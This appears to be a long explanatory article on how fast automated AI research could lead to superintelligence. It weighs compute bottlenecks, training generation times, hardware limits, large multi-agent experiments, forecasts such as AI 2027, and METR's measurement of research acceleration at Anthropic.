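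At a σ of 0.5, the ceiling is 1 divided by the share of research output that experiments account for. If that share is a tenth, unlimited researchers could raise output tenfold. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that researchers' pay makes up only about a third of the cost of developing a model, even though computing at the leading companies has grown faster than staff, which should have made researchers relatively scarce. If companies divide their budgets sensibly and experiments account for the other two thirds, the ceiling is only 1.5.

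### Two answers from the same data

Whitfill and Wu tried to measure σ from how AI companies responded to prices. They collected 27 yearly observations from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. For each observation, they estimated the average wage, the rental price of computing, the number of staff and the amount of computing used for research. Computing became much cheaper relative to wages over this period, and the companies used far more of it per employee. From this pattern they estimated a σ of 2.58, high enough for AI researchers to make up for a fixed supply of chips.

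Whitfill and Wu then repeated the calculation to account for the possibility that experiments might have to grow with the largest models. They divided a company's research computing by the computing used to train its models, which gives the number of experiments it could run at close to full scale. If both quantities grew a hundredfold, the company could run no more of these experiments than before. Measured this way, each experiment had become more expensive relative to wages, even though computing had become cheaper. This version gave a σ of −0.10. A negative value makes no sense in the equation, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from zero. A σ of zero would mean that extra researchers are useless without extra experiments.

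The data can't show which version is right. Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for research computing, so they assumed that every company always used a third as much computing for research as for training, a ratio reported for OpenAI in 2024. This assumption fixes the number of full-scale experiments in advance, so they warn that the second estimate could be badly wrong. A ratio of one third is also hard to reconcile with the estimate that OpenAI used nine times as much computing for experiments as for final training runs. Assuming the wrong ratio wouldn't affect their results unless the true ratio changed over the years.

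The first version is also less certain than its headline figure suggests. It gave 1.49 for the years from 2020 onwards, and 0.89 when Whitfill and Wu calculated the price of computing differently. They describe these results as qualitatively similar, although 0.89 is on the other side of the threshold. The difference might matter little in practice. If labour and experiments are equally important at the start, a value of 0.89 limits research effort to a little over 300 times its original level, which still allows an enormous acceleration.

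### Getting more from each experiment

In reply to the bottleneck argument, Davidson says AI researchers could learn more from the same chips by testing ideas on small models, choosing their experiments better and using less compute for each training run. Eth and Davidson accept that a shortage of chips would slow progress, but think such workarounds could still allow an intelligence explosion.

If researchers can predict how a method will work at full scale by testing it at a thousandth of that scale, they can run a thousand times as many tests with the same compute. Whitfill and Wu include this multiplier in their equation and point out that a fixed multiplier doesn't change the conditions for an intelligence explosion. It would have to keep growing, which could happen if AI became steadily better at predicting large-scale results from small experiments. Better judgement about which experiments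 to run would help in the same way. A team that once needed ten experiments to find a useful improvement, and now needs two, in effect has five times as much experiment compute.

Training runs that need less computing are a weaker answer to the limit on experiments. Better software reduces the computing needed to experiment on a model of a given ability, but it also lets developers train a more capable model on the same cluster. If the models used in experiments have to improve at the same rate, developers can run no more experiments than before.

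Some evidence suggests that researchers miss a lot in small experiments. Cunningham and colleagues cite a study in which the efficiency of the main training run improved 2.5-fold a year for the largest models but 1.5-fold a year for small ones. Over five years, those rates compound to a 98-fold gain for the largest models and less than an eightfold gain for small ones. The transformer may be one of many methods that researchers would have undervalued in small experiments.

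The same finding raises a problem for the finished models. In an extreme case that Cunningham and colleagues describe, a better algorithm helps only if the training run is large enough. AI researchers with a fixed number of chips could then keep inventing better algorithms, but their models would stop improving until someone bought more chips.

Companies seem willing to divert some research chips to AI labour. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing used to run AI for coding had grown 100-fold in six months. It didn't give the starting share, so this could be a rise from 0.01% to 1% or from 0.5% to 50%. Cunningham and colleagues suggest a better test, in which a company gives its teams random amounts of labour and computing and compares their progress. They admit this would be expensive, so they also propose asking research managers how much they could achieve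 with twice the staff or twice the chips.

Chan and colleagues call the evidence on this bottleneck mixed. Tadepalli leaves it out of the model, and including it would probably lower the share of combinations that produced an explosion, which was 49%. Davidson and Houlden's forecast corresponds to a σ of 1. With a σ of 0.5 and the same equal weights, research would speed up at most about twofold when AI took over, compared with the eightfold jump they expected.

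### The time it takes to train a successor

Even with plenty of experiments, AI researchers have to train a new model before it can help them. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, Ord (2026) defines the generation time of this feedback loop as the time from one improvement to the next one it helps produce. The growth equations behind most estimates leave out this delay because they treat AI as improving itself continuously, which is how they can reach infinity within a couple of years.

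Ord shows that growth can reach infinity in a finite time only if the generation times shrink towards zero quickly enough for their sum to be finite. Solomonoff's series meets this condition because each generation takes half as long as the one before. Generations of 1, ½, ⅓, ¼ of a year and so on also shrink towards zero, but so slowly that their sum passes any limit. If every generation takes at least a month, at most twelve finite improvements can happen in a year, so their total is finite.

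The size of each improvement matters little to this result, as long as the total keeps growing without limit. In one of Ord's examples, an AI's ability rises by an astronomically larger factor each time, but the nth generation takes 1/n of a year, so ability never becomes infinite in a finite time. In another, each generation adds less than the one before, but the nth takes 1/n^1.01 of a year, and ability becomes infinite after about a century. The AI in the first example would be far ahead for almost all of that century. Whether growth eventually becomes infinite is therefore a poor guide to how fast takeoff would be.

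Between ordinary exponential growth and growth towards infinity there is a class that most models overlook. Ord's simplest example is

dA/dt = A × log A

where A is the AI's ability. The logarithm of A then grows exponentially, so A might go from 10 to 100, then to 10,000 and then to 100 million, in equal intervals. This could happen if each AI researcher became slightly more productive as the number of researchers grew, because they could use one another's discoveries. In continuous equations the class is narrow, and a small change in the returns to research would take growth out of it. But if generations have a fixed length, it covers every case in which growth is faster than exponential. With six-month generations, the sequence above would take only 18 months.

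Ord thinks generation times will probably stop falling while they are still well above zero. An AI can rewrite the software around itself in seconds, but improving the main training run takes months, and replacing the machines that print today's most advanced chips could take decades. If the slower parts stayed the same, the fastest loops would soon run out of improvements. He expects growth to speed up while automation shortens the generations, then continue at a fast exponential rate, and finally level off. He considers even a constant tenfold acceleration dangerous, since it would produce a decade of progress each year.

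AI companies could partly overcome this limit by using better software to shorten training. In Forethought's analysis, as Ord describes it, each AI speeds up the training of the next, although Eth and Davidson don't claim this could go on forever. In the example of five successive models that each take three months to train, takeoff lasts at least 15 months. If each model trained in half the time of the one before, all five would take just under six months. With a minimum training time of one month per model, they would take seven and a half months.

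Developers who use a gain in software efficiency to shorten training can't also use it to increase a model's effective compute. To halve the training time and double the effective compute of each model, they would need software to become four times as efficient between one model and the next. Four such steps would require a 256-fold gain, about five years of progress at threefold a year, in less than six months. Developers could also improve a model without retraining it from scratch, for example by giving it better tools or further training. These methods are much quicker, but they may not take an AI from human level to superintelligence.

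### Work that AI speeds up unevenly

Cunningham and colleagues ask how much an improvement in AI must help research for progress to keep accelerating without more staff or chips. They call this a self-sustaining acceleration. They measure AI's abilities with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests into one score. Claude Opus 4.8, for example, scored one point higher than Opus 4.7.

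They first estimate the return to research, which resembles r but also counts computing as a research input. Software efficiency and research effort have both roughly tripled each year, which gives a return of about 1. They estimate from earlier models that about 17% more effective compute adds one point to the score. Each point makes further software improvements harder to find, and it has to make research about 15% more productive to offset this.

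AI does not seem to have reached that threshold. In a survey, Anthropic's staff reported that AI made them four times as productive, after a rise of 16 points since February 2025. If every point contributed equally, each raised productivity by 9%. Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is probably too high, but they also think the benefit of each point has been rising, so the threshold could be close.

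The threshold is uncertain. In another estimate they cite, which covers every stage of training, software efficiency grows tenfold a year. If research effort still triples, the return to research is about 2.1 and the threshold falls to 7%, below the survey's 9%. But if AI has only doubled productivity, each point is worth about 4%, which is below both thresholds.

An acceleration could also stall because AI improves some parts of the work much more than others. Suppose two processes each use half the computing needed to train a model, and AI can improve only one of them. Making that process ten times as efficient cuts the total to 55%, and even eliminating it would only halve the total. Some improvements are also limited in size. If a program uses half of a chip's capacity, better code can at most double its speed. Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to help most where its work takes few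 resources to check, as in making models run faster, and less with new model designs, which take many resources to test. Progress might then come in spurts that end when the easy improvements run out.

They also consider a narrow acceleration, in which AI gets rapidly better at programming and mathematics but not at work that has little training data or no clear measure of success. Such an AI would be too narrow to count as superintelligence, but it might discover a way to learn from much less data, and its progress could then spread to other fields.

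### Feedback through chips and money

All of these limits are tighter if the number of chips is fixed. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) models an economy in which progress in one field makes research in others more productive. Better software helps engineers design better chips, which run more AI researchers and more experiments. Extra output also pays for further research. Growth becomes explosive if these effects together outweigh the rising difficulty of finding new ideas, even if software progress alone would not.

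In a simple simulation based on recent trends in AI, Davidson and colleagues fully automated software research but only 5% of the work in other sectors. Growth became infinite within six years. By Ord's argument, that couldn't happen in reality unless generation times shrank to zero, but the simulated economy would be growing extraordinarily fast well before then. Davidson and colleagues also find that tasks which resist automation don't prevent the explosion if AI takes over the other tasks quickly enough.

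Forethought estimates the chance that each of three feedback loops could sustain an acceleration: about 50% for software improvements by themselves, about 65% for improvements in chip technology, and about 80% for making more chips. Making more chips may be the most likely because a company can build another factory without discovering anything new. But factories take years to build, so the loops most likely to keep accelerating are also the slowest to start. They make a takeoff of several years more plausible but add little support for one that lasts months.

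### When hardware runs short

A chip shortage could also delay superintelligence after researchers have worked out how to build it. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (Burtsev, 2026) examines this with a model in which AI's ability runs from 0 today to 1, the most that current methods could achieve, with AGI at 0.5 and superintelligence at 0.8. Improvements take half a year to feed back into research. The step from AGI to superintelligence takes from 53 years to just over five months, depending on how strong that feedback is.

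Burtsev considers a scenario in which the software advances needed to get from AGI to superintelligence would take 11.8 years. Hardware headroom is the computing capacity available when the software for AGI is ready, divided by the capacity that AGI needs. Superintelligence needs 100 times as much capacity as AGI, and available capacity grows by about 28% a year. With a headroom of 8, capacity has to grow another 12.5-fold, which takes 10.1 years. The hardware is therefore ready before the software, and the transition still takes 11.8 years.

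With a headroom of 2, capacity has to grow 50-fold, and superintelligence arrives 15.6 years after AGI. With a headroom of 0.75, there isn't enough hardware even for AGI, so it arrives about 14 months late. Capacity then has to grow the full 100-fold, which takes another 18.4 years.

Burtsev chose all these numbers to illustrate the mechanism, and none is a forecast. The assumed growth in capacity is particularly slow, since Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that the world's AI computing capacity grows about 3.3-fold a year. The table applies the same equations to Burtsev's fastest scenario as well, in which software alone would take about five months:

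| Headroom at AGI | Slower software, capacity up 28% a year | Fastest software, capacity up 28% a year | Fastest software, capacity up 3.3-fold a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 11.8 years | 10.1 years | 2.1 years |
| 2 | 15.6 years | 15.6 years | 3.3 years |
| 0.75 | 18.4 years | 18.4 years | 3.9 years |

When software improves fastest, hardware limits the speed of takeoff in every row. A takeoff that would have taken five months takes two to four years, even if capacity keeps growing at its recent rate.

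These headrooms are tiny compared with the estimates of how many copies a company could run. If AGI's requirement is the computing for a single copy, a headroom of 8 means eight copies. A company with enough chips for 20 million AGIs could use them to run 200,000 superintelligences that each needed 100 times as much computing. The shortage is more believable for training, which can take up a company's largest cluster for months. If training a superintelligence took 100 times as much computing as that cluster could supply, the company would have to wait for new chips or find a much more efficient training method.

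## 2026: what thousands of AI agents can do together

Even with plenty of chips, a million copies will speed up research only as far as they can work on it together. The growth equation assumes that each extra researcher always adds something, though its exponent λ makes each one add less than the last. In 2026 OpenAI and Microsoft Research each ran a thousand or more AI agents on a single task, which gives some evidence about whether that assumption is right. An agent is a copy of a model that can use tools, such as a programming environment, and works through a task step by step.

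### Copies as colleagues

A company that wants a thousand more human researchers has to find and train them. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) points out that educating people takes years, while adding computing power is much quicker and cheaper. A new copy of an AI agent can also start with everything in an experienced copy's context.

Copies can also share what they learn. A commenter on *We are headed into an extreme compute overhang* suggested that millions of copies could send their new or difficult cases to a central cluster. The cluster would keep training the model on these cases and send back updates of a few megabytes, so most copies would never be more than hours out of date. Another commenter objected that training a model on one task tends to make it worse at others, so developers couldn't merge a million specialists into one model. devrandom, who wrote the post, replied that most of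 what a copy learns fits in a short written summary, and that one shared update an hour might be enough.

Another advantage of AI copies is that they presumably won't leave to start a rival company. The economist Phil Trammell makes this point in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* (2026), which summarises a paper he published in July.

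Identical copies of an AI have the same blind spots. Trammell suggests that a hundred Einsteins might have taken longer to advance quantum mechanics than one Einstein and one Bohr. He expects that developers will eventually be able to make a team of AIs more varied than a human team, though today's copies are much less varied. One drawback of variety is that copies with different parameters can't all use the same update.

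Copies also repeat one another's work. *Stateless Language Agents* (2026) describes four agents improving a program that reads XML files. Within 13 minutes, two of them had each built the same two features, and the second version of each feature added nothing to the best score. The agents shared notes, but the first overlap began before either agent could see the other's attempt. Before the second, one agent had announced what it was doing, but the other would have learned of this only by rereading the right note.

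### Steps that have to wait

Some work can't be divided at all, because each step needs the result of the one before. Amdahl's law, which comes from computer design, gives the effect. If a fraction s of a job is strictly sequential and N workers share the rest equally, then

speed-up = 1 / (s + (1 − s)/N)

Suppose a project would take one researcher 100 weeks, and five of those weeks are sequential:

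| Researchers | Time needed | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 weeks | none |
| 10 | 14.5 weeks | 6.9 times |
| 100 | 6 weeks | 17 times |
| 1,000 | 5.1 weeks | 19.6 times |
| 1 million | 5 weeks | 20 times |

Going from a thousand researchers to a million saves about 16 hours. No number of researchers can finish in less than five weeks.

Unlike adding more copies, faster thinking also shortens the steps that must be done in sequence. If each of the million researchers thought ten times as fast, they could finish the five-week project in half a week. But this speeds up only the thinking. If half of the five weeks were spent waiting for trial models to train, the project would still take about 2.75 weeks.

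*The Novelty Bottleneck* (2026) goes further, arguing that insight itself is sequential. On this view, extra copies can tune and test existing methods but can't help invent a new kind of AI, while an AI that thought 100 times as fast as a person could fit a year of insights into a few days. This seems too strong. If nobody knows which of a hundred approaches will work, a hundred copies can try one each. They can't shorten the reasoning that leads to the answer, but they avoid spending years on the wrong approaches first.

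Trying many times in parallel also has limits. OpenAI researcher Noam Brown gives an example in his lecture slides *RL for LLMs* (2026). Minerva, an older model, scored 33.6% on a mathematics test with one attempt at each problem, and 50.3% when researchers took its most common answer from many attempts. The gains stopped before 100 attempts. Brown notes that parallel methods like this give an answer sooner than one long chain of reasoning, but use computing power less efficiently.

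### Trammell's ceiling

Trammell thinks the usual growth equation is the wrong way to model a sudden large increase in AI labour, because it puts no limit on how much research can happen at once. He imagines trying to double the productivity of a factory that makes robots. No number of today's engineers could do it in ten minutes, because they would have to find improvements, install them and test them, probably several times over.

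He therefore adds a ceiling to the model:

effective research input = the smaller of E and P

E is the labour and other resources available for research. P is the most labour and other resources that people or AIs can use at once with existing "parallelization technology", meaning whatever helps them divide up research, do the parts at the same time and combine the results. Examples include software that coordinates teams of agents and an accurate simulator of the robot factory, which would let engineers test many changes at once.

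What happens after automation depends on how fast P rises. If P keeps up with E, the usual equation still holds. If P rises more slowly than E but faster than the technology being improved, an explosion still occurs, but more slowly. If P rises only fast enough to sustain ordinary exponential growth, automation may speed up progress without making it accelerate indefinitely.

In a takeoff lasting months, how much research labour can be put to use on the first day may matter more than how fast that limit rises. In an earlier example, 20 million AI researchers multiplied research labour about 2,000-fold, which made progress almost 100 times as fast when λ was 0.6. If existing methods could use only ten times today's research labour, progress would be about four times as fast until somebody found a way to use the remaining AI researchers.

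Trammell expects P to jump when AI takes over research, because copies of an AI are much easier to brief and coordinate than people. He also thinks that in the past, a shortage of researchers usually held back progress more than the difficulty of coordinating them did, which makes it hard to learn much about P from history. He says researchers have barely studied it. To measure P, he proposes giving larger and larger groups of agents the same problem, such as training a small language model more efficiently, and comparing how far they get in a fixed time.

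### Ten thousand agents and one proof

OpenAI ran something like the largest-scale version of this experiment in September 2026, on a mathematics problem. The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids flow, and for about 90 years nobody knew whether a smooth three-dimensional flow could break down, with speeds growing without limit in finite time. OpenAI's agents proved that it can when a smooth outside force acts on the fluid. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) describes how they did it.

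OpenAI divided the agents into groups whose members could message one another. Staff asked some groups to prove that flows always stay smooth and others to disprove it. Other groups worked on different famous problems and some easier ones. One easier problem concerned the Euler equations, which describe a fluid without viscosity, and nearly 100 agents solved it in about 50 hours. OpenAI then moved agents from the other problems to Navier–Stokes and gave them the Euler solution. Staff also encouraged the groups to try different approaches, and later used Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, to collect each group's most useful insights and pass them on.

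The group that found the proof had about 10,000 agents running at once and finished 88 hours after the first agents started. Another model, GPT-6 Astra, took 17 more hours to rewrite the proof in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step, and to verify it. According to Scientific American, the mathematician Tristan Buckmaster alleges that OpenAI heard about his progress with Levent Alpöge on the same problem and adopted their method, but OpenAI denies this.

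The agents wrote about 130 billion tokens and sent 2.7 million messages while working on Navier–Stokes. If 10,000 of them ran throughout, they worked for a combined century, each writing about 41 tokens a second and sending about three messages an hour. OpenAI's executives put the cost in the "millions of dollars", according to Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026). Gusev and Bernal Neira's *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) cites a rough outside estimate that a customer would have paid up to about $10 million and that OpenAI's own computing cost nearer $1 million.

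If OpenAI can generate 10 trillion tokens a day, as Chan and colleagues estimate, the agents used about a third of one per cent of its capacity. The true share was probably higher, because a more advanced model is likely to need more computing per token, but OpenAI could probably still have put many more agents on the problem.

It's much harder to say how much the group's size mattered. OpenAI started the project because its newest internal model had suddenly become much better at mathematics, and it switched the agents to an even better version partway through. OpenAI doesn't report trying the same problem with a single agent, a small team, or 10,000 copies of an older model.

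Much smaller groups have also produced major results. The Euler proof took about 5,000 agent-hours, compared with up to 880,000 for Navier–Stokes. Gusev and Bernal Neira recount that in August, an unreleased version of Anthropic's Claude attempted the Riemann hypothesis, which says that all the important zeros of a certain function lie on one line. Claude didn't prove the hypothesis, but it raised the share of these zeros known to lie on the line from about 42% to more than 66%. It coordinated about 60 agents and wrote 31 million tokens of mathematics, roughly a four-thousandth of what OpenAI's agents wrote. Because the problems differ in difficulty, the comparison can't show what the other 9,900 agents contributed, but it does suggest that the results depended a lot on the strength of the model.

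OpenAI's staff also helped manage the 10,000 agents by choosing the problem, moving agents to it when the Euler proof made it look promising, and deciding when groups should exchange ideas.

### One agent against many

Experiments that use the same model and change only the number of agents give clearer answers, and the earlier ones were discouraging. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (2025) found that on a test of online research, agents that worked separately and combined their answers at the end did 35% worse than one agent, though groups with more structure did slightly better. *Silo-Bench* (2026) tested groups of 2 to 100 agents and found that the models largely failed to coordinate 50 or more. In *More Capable, Less Cooperative?* (2026), doubling a group from 10 agents to 20 usually increased the number of tasks completed, but efficiency fell from 99.8% to 73.2% for Google's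 Gemini 2.5 Pro and from 95.4% to 46.8% for OpenAI's o3-mini.

Later systems could handle larger groups. In *Agensh* (Zhan, Song and colleagues, 2026), copies of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol spent six hours recreating large programs from scratch. No agent was in charge, so each one announced which part it would work on, tested its work and merged it into the shared program. On the five hardest programs, a single agent's version passed an average of 19.3% of the tests, compared with 20.7% for eight agents, 26.5% for 32 and 28.8% for 128.

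For one of these programs, a document converter called Pandoc, Zhan and colleagues tested up to 1,024 agents. The score rose from 33.9% with one agent to 50.9% with 128 and 55.1% with 1,024. Each doubling up to 128 agents added about 2.4 percentage points on average, and each doubling after that added about 1.4. The larger groups were also quicker. With 128 agents, the program passed 30% of its tests within half an hour, while a single agent had not reached 30% after two hours.

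The returns clearly diminished as groups grew, but they had not reached zero at a thousand agents. The larger groups used far more computing in total, so these results don't show whether one agent could have done as well with the same amount of computing and more time.

In *Avalon-M1*, Zarov, Course and colleagues (2026) trained a model to work as an organisation, in which a chief executive agent hires up to eight specialists. They compared it with a single agent that kept working until it had written as many tokens as the whole organisation. Their average scores across 12 tests were similar, but the single agent took about three times as long. Most of the improvement in quality came from the extra computing, and the team's main benefit was speed.

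By Amdahl's law, if nine agents finish a job three times as fast as one, a quarter of the work is effectively sequential. If that share stayed the same, even unlimited agents would be at most four times as fast as one. But the share varies a good deal between tasks and includes time lost to coordination. Zarov and colleagues found that on long projects, coordination took up 12% of working time with one specialist and 30% with eight. Hiring eight specialists raised the score on a test of professional work from 21.4% to 37.0%, but lowered the score on a test of using a computer through typed commands from 48.3% to 41.6%.

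Training made a large difference. When Zarov and colleagues put two other models into the same organisation without training them for it, each did worse on 12 of 16 tests than it had alone. This supports Trammell's expectation that developers can raise the ceiling, and suggests that copies of a human-level AI wouldn't automatically work well together.

### Proofs and experiments

Mathematics suits large teams unusually well. *Roadmap to a Roadmap* (2020), which discusses when a crash programme to build AGI might work, argues that a project can use enormous resources well if it has several approaches to try at once and gets prompt feedback on them. A hard theorem often allows many approaches, and one correct proof is enough. Once Lean has checked a step, every other agent can rely on it.

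Agents can produce even theoretical work faster than people can review it if checking isn't automatic. Gusev and Bernal Neira gave groups of ordinary coding agents topics in optimisation theory and physical science and told them to keep making progress. Within weeks the agents had produced so much that the researchers expected a full review to take months. They had found no major scientific errors in the part they had reviewed.

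Checking is harder still in much of AI research, because trial training runs take time and their results vary by chance. Suppose 10,000 agents each propose a change to the training method, and ten of the changes help. If small trials make 5% of the useless changes look helpful, the company gets about 500 false successes along with the ten real ones. It then has to repeat the trials at a larger scale to tell them apart, which uses chips that are already scarce. Improvements can also interfere with one another, so combining two of them may work no better than using one.

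The little evidence there is on AI research by groups of agents suggests the same. *Scaling Discovery Requires Forgetting* (2026) compared four agents working in parallel with a single agent on four tasks. The four did better on three of them, including a programming contest problem on which they scored 21% higher. They did no better on the fourth, improving the training of a small language model. *Does AI speed up research?* estimates that by March 2026 an agent could improve a leading AI algorithm by about as much as a professional could in a week, but that running the agent twice didn't produce two weeks' improvement.

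Four agents are too few to show what thousands would do. Also, some parts of AI research are more like mathematics. For example, a programmer can measure within seconds whether a new version of a chip's low-level code runs faster. On such tasks, *AReaL-RSI* (2026) found that agents with specialised roles and shared results produced code that ran in 2% to 28% less time than code from agents working independently.

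## 2025 and 2026: takeoff forecasts and the measured speed-up at AI companies

The scenario *AI 2027*, which Daniel Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander and colleagues published in April 2025, put dates and numbers on the whole path from automated research to superintelligence. Kokotajlo leads the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI. In the story, a fictional company called OpenBrain automates its programming, then the rest of its research, and has a superintelligence by the end of 2027. The takeoff forecast behind it has four milestones. The last column compares the speed of AI research with what it would be if people did all the work:

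| Milestone | Date in the scenario | Speed of AI research |
|---|---|---|
| AI does the work of the best programmers, quickly and cheaply | March 2027 | 5 times |
| AI does the work of the best AI researchers, quickly and cheaply | August 2027 | 25 times |
| AI is far better at AI research than the best people | November 2027 | 250 times |
| AI is far better than the best people at all cognitive work | December 2027 | 2,000 times |

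In the AI 2027 scenario, a fictional company called OpenBrain runs 200,000 copies of its AI programmer in March 2027. Together they do as much work as 50,000 of the best human programmers working at 30 times normal speed. AI research becomes only four or five times faster, because programming is just one part of it and each extra programmer helps less than the last.

By September in the scenario, the company runs 300,000 copies of a model that is better at AI research than any person and thinks roughly 50 times as fast. Multiplying copies by speed gives 2.5 times as much thinking as in March, but algorithms improve more than ten times as fast as they did then, so most of the acceleration comes from each copy being a better researcher. Algorithms would improve even faster if the copies had more chips for experiments.

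The forecast allows for the later steps being hard. The progress it expects in the five months between the first two milestones would take 2 to 10 years at the human pace, depending on whether the multiplier is nearer 5 or 25. The progress it expects in the next three months would take 6 to 62 years.

### Revisions before November 2026

Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) checked the scenario's predictions for 2025 in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* and found that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the predicted pace. For example, the best model in mid-2025 scored 74.5% on a widely used programming test, while the scenario had predicted 85%. But OpenAI's yearly revenue was about $20 billion, slightly above the predicted $18 billion.

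Stretching the scenario to match the slower pace put the takeoff between late 2027 and mid-2029. Lifland and Kokotajlo also expected growth in training compute and staff to slow, which moved the takeoff to between mid-2028 and mid-2030. Kokotajlo's median estimate for the time from fully automated programming to superintelligence was about one year, and Lifland's was about two.

In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, raised their estimate of the pace to between 70% and 90% of the scenario's. They also introduced a simple way to forecast the Automated Coder, an AI so useful that the leading company would rather lose its human programmers than stop using AI for coding. If U is how many times faster AI makes programmers today, they assume that U − 1 doubles at regular intervals until U reaches 20:

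time remaining = doubling time × log₂(19 / (U − 1))

Kokotajlo's median estimates were 2 for U and five months for the doubling time. These values imply that the Automated Coder arrives after about 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, in May 2028. After weighing this method against others, Kokotajlo gave a median of November 2027 for the Automated Coder, Halstead gave January 2029 and Lifland gave January 2030. Lifland also gave a 10% chance that it would not arrive before October 2070.

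They also changed their main model so that software improvements take effect only after the company trains a new AI with them. This makes very fast takeoffs less likely, for the reason Ord gives in his work on generation times.

### METR's assessment of Anthropic

The best public evidence on how much AI already speeds up AI research comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) summarises the results. METR had the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff at Anthropic for eleven weeks, from 12 August to 29 October. It interviewed about 15 employees and examined internal data on test scores, training compute, staffing and AI use.

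METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though it would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times as fast. METR estimated that scores on AECI, Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

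Other reasonable ways of analysing the scores gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from every developer, the figure fell to 1.4. METR suggested that the difference may arise because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, which would exaggerate the later rise, or because Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than other developers do.

METR was confident that the acceleration did not come from faster growth in training compute. It guessed that AI caused most of the current acceleration, perhaps about 80%, although other causes probably mattered when it began in late 2025. METR also reported that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training a model without human help. Anthropic's researchers described early signs that AI might soon be able to do so.

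Readers can't check the 80% figure. METR says that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, and that Anthropic said it did this to avoid helping other developers. The missing material includes estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks, according to Bot Mutiny. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. That would be an important answer to the argument that experiments will soon hold research back, but the analysis behind it is also missing.

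### Other explanations for the acceleration

Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, discusses a simpler reading of Anthropic's scores. (RSI stands for recursive self-improvement, or AI improving AI.) The scores of Anthropic's released models alone could show a single jump, when the company introduced its Mythos models, and otherwise the same pace as before. Mowshowitz thinks the unreleased models in METR's data rule out this reading. In *dprkay's Shortform*, dprkay (2026) replotted the scores and found that a jump at Mythos followed by growth 1.63 times as fast as before fit them quite well.

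A more serious challenge is that coding agents may not have caused the speed-up. The blogger nostalgebraist points out in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a thread that dates from 2024, that scores for the industry's best models also began rising about twice as fast in 2024. That acceleration came from OpenAI around the time it introduced reasoning models, when coding agents were too weak to have caused it. Anthropic had no such acceleration until late 2025, and its own was about the same size, so it may simply have gained from large-scale reasoning training later than OpenAI did.

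This would help explain why the figure for all developers is only 1.4, since OpenAI's earlier acceleration is already part of the historical rate. It also fits METR's view that AI wasn't the only cause in late 2025. But METR's guess of 80% is about the acceleration in October 2026, and METR had seen internal evidence that nostalgebraist had not. They disagree about what has already happened at one company, and the redacted evidence might well settle it.

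The answer also matters for takeoff because a better training method can produce a one-time increase in the pace of progress, whereas AI that speeds up research may keep getting better at speeding it up.

### What the companies measure

Anthropic had been more cautious in public. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), the company said publicly in August that its research had sped up by a factor of less than two. A private version of its report gave a central estimate just under two, and Anthropic thought the true figure was probably lower. METR calculated from figures in the private version that one of the main indicators implied a factor of 1.97.

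A factor of two matters because Anthropic uses it as a threshold in its safety policy. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, explains that to meet the threshold, progress has to be twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much, and automation has to be a plausible cause. In its filing for a stock market listing, Anthropic said it "may imminently meet" this threshold. Cotra thinks it already has. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) finds it plausible that the models Anthropic had in mid-July had already crossed an early warning threshold. Cotra now works at METR but didn't take part in the assessment.

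Anthropic also tracks the share of its research work that AI does with only high-level supervision, which has risen from 1% to 26%. Under the formulas in Davidson's 2023 model, fully automating 26% of research tasks would multiply research output by between 1.35 and 2.5. The real effect could be larger, because AI also helps with closely supervised work, or smaller, because even high-level supervision takes time.

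OpenAI published comparable figures in November, in *Research acceleration*. When staff gave its agents research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, the agents completed an estimated 46% without help in October, up from 23% in March. They succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but only 25% of those that involved writing code to serve models to users. Staff choose which tasks to hand over, so the agents would probably do worse on a random selection of research tasks.

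These results suggest that real research is much harder for AI than tests are. OpenAI's agents succeeded at nearly half of the two- to four-hour tasks, so their time horizon on the company's own research was roughly two to four hours. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* gives a time horizon of at least 16 hours on METR's standard tests for Claude Mythos Preview, a model from several months earlier.

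Other measurements start from what employees produce. Anthropic reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code a day as before AI. A note from METR (2026) shows how this could imply a much smaller gain in research. If coding took up half of a researcher's time, and coding and other work matter equally, then

8^0.5 ≈ 2.8

so a researcher would get about 2.8 times as much done. If AI speeds up unimportant code more than important code, the figure falls to between 2.3 and 2.7. It would be lower still if AI writes longer programs to do the same job, or code that nobody would have bothered to write before.

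Anthropic has also asked its staff how much AI speeds them up. In May, METR (2026) reviewed one of these surveys and found it weak evidence, partly because few people answered and because such questions are hard to answer accurately.

### Why a doubled pace can fade

If AI doubles the overall pace of progress, it has to speed up researchers by much more than a factor of two. Cotra's reasoning has three steps. AI models improve because companies use more training compute and because they find better software. If only software speeds up, it has to make up for the part that doesn't. Let f be the share of earlier progress that came from software. To double the total, software has to improve

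(1 + f) / f

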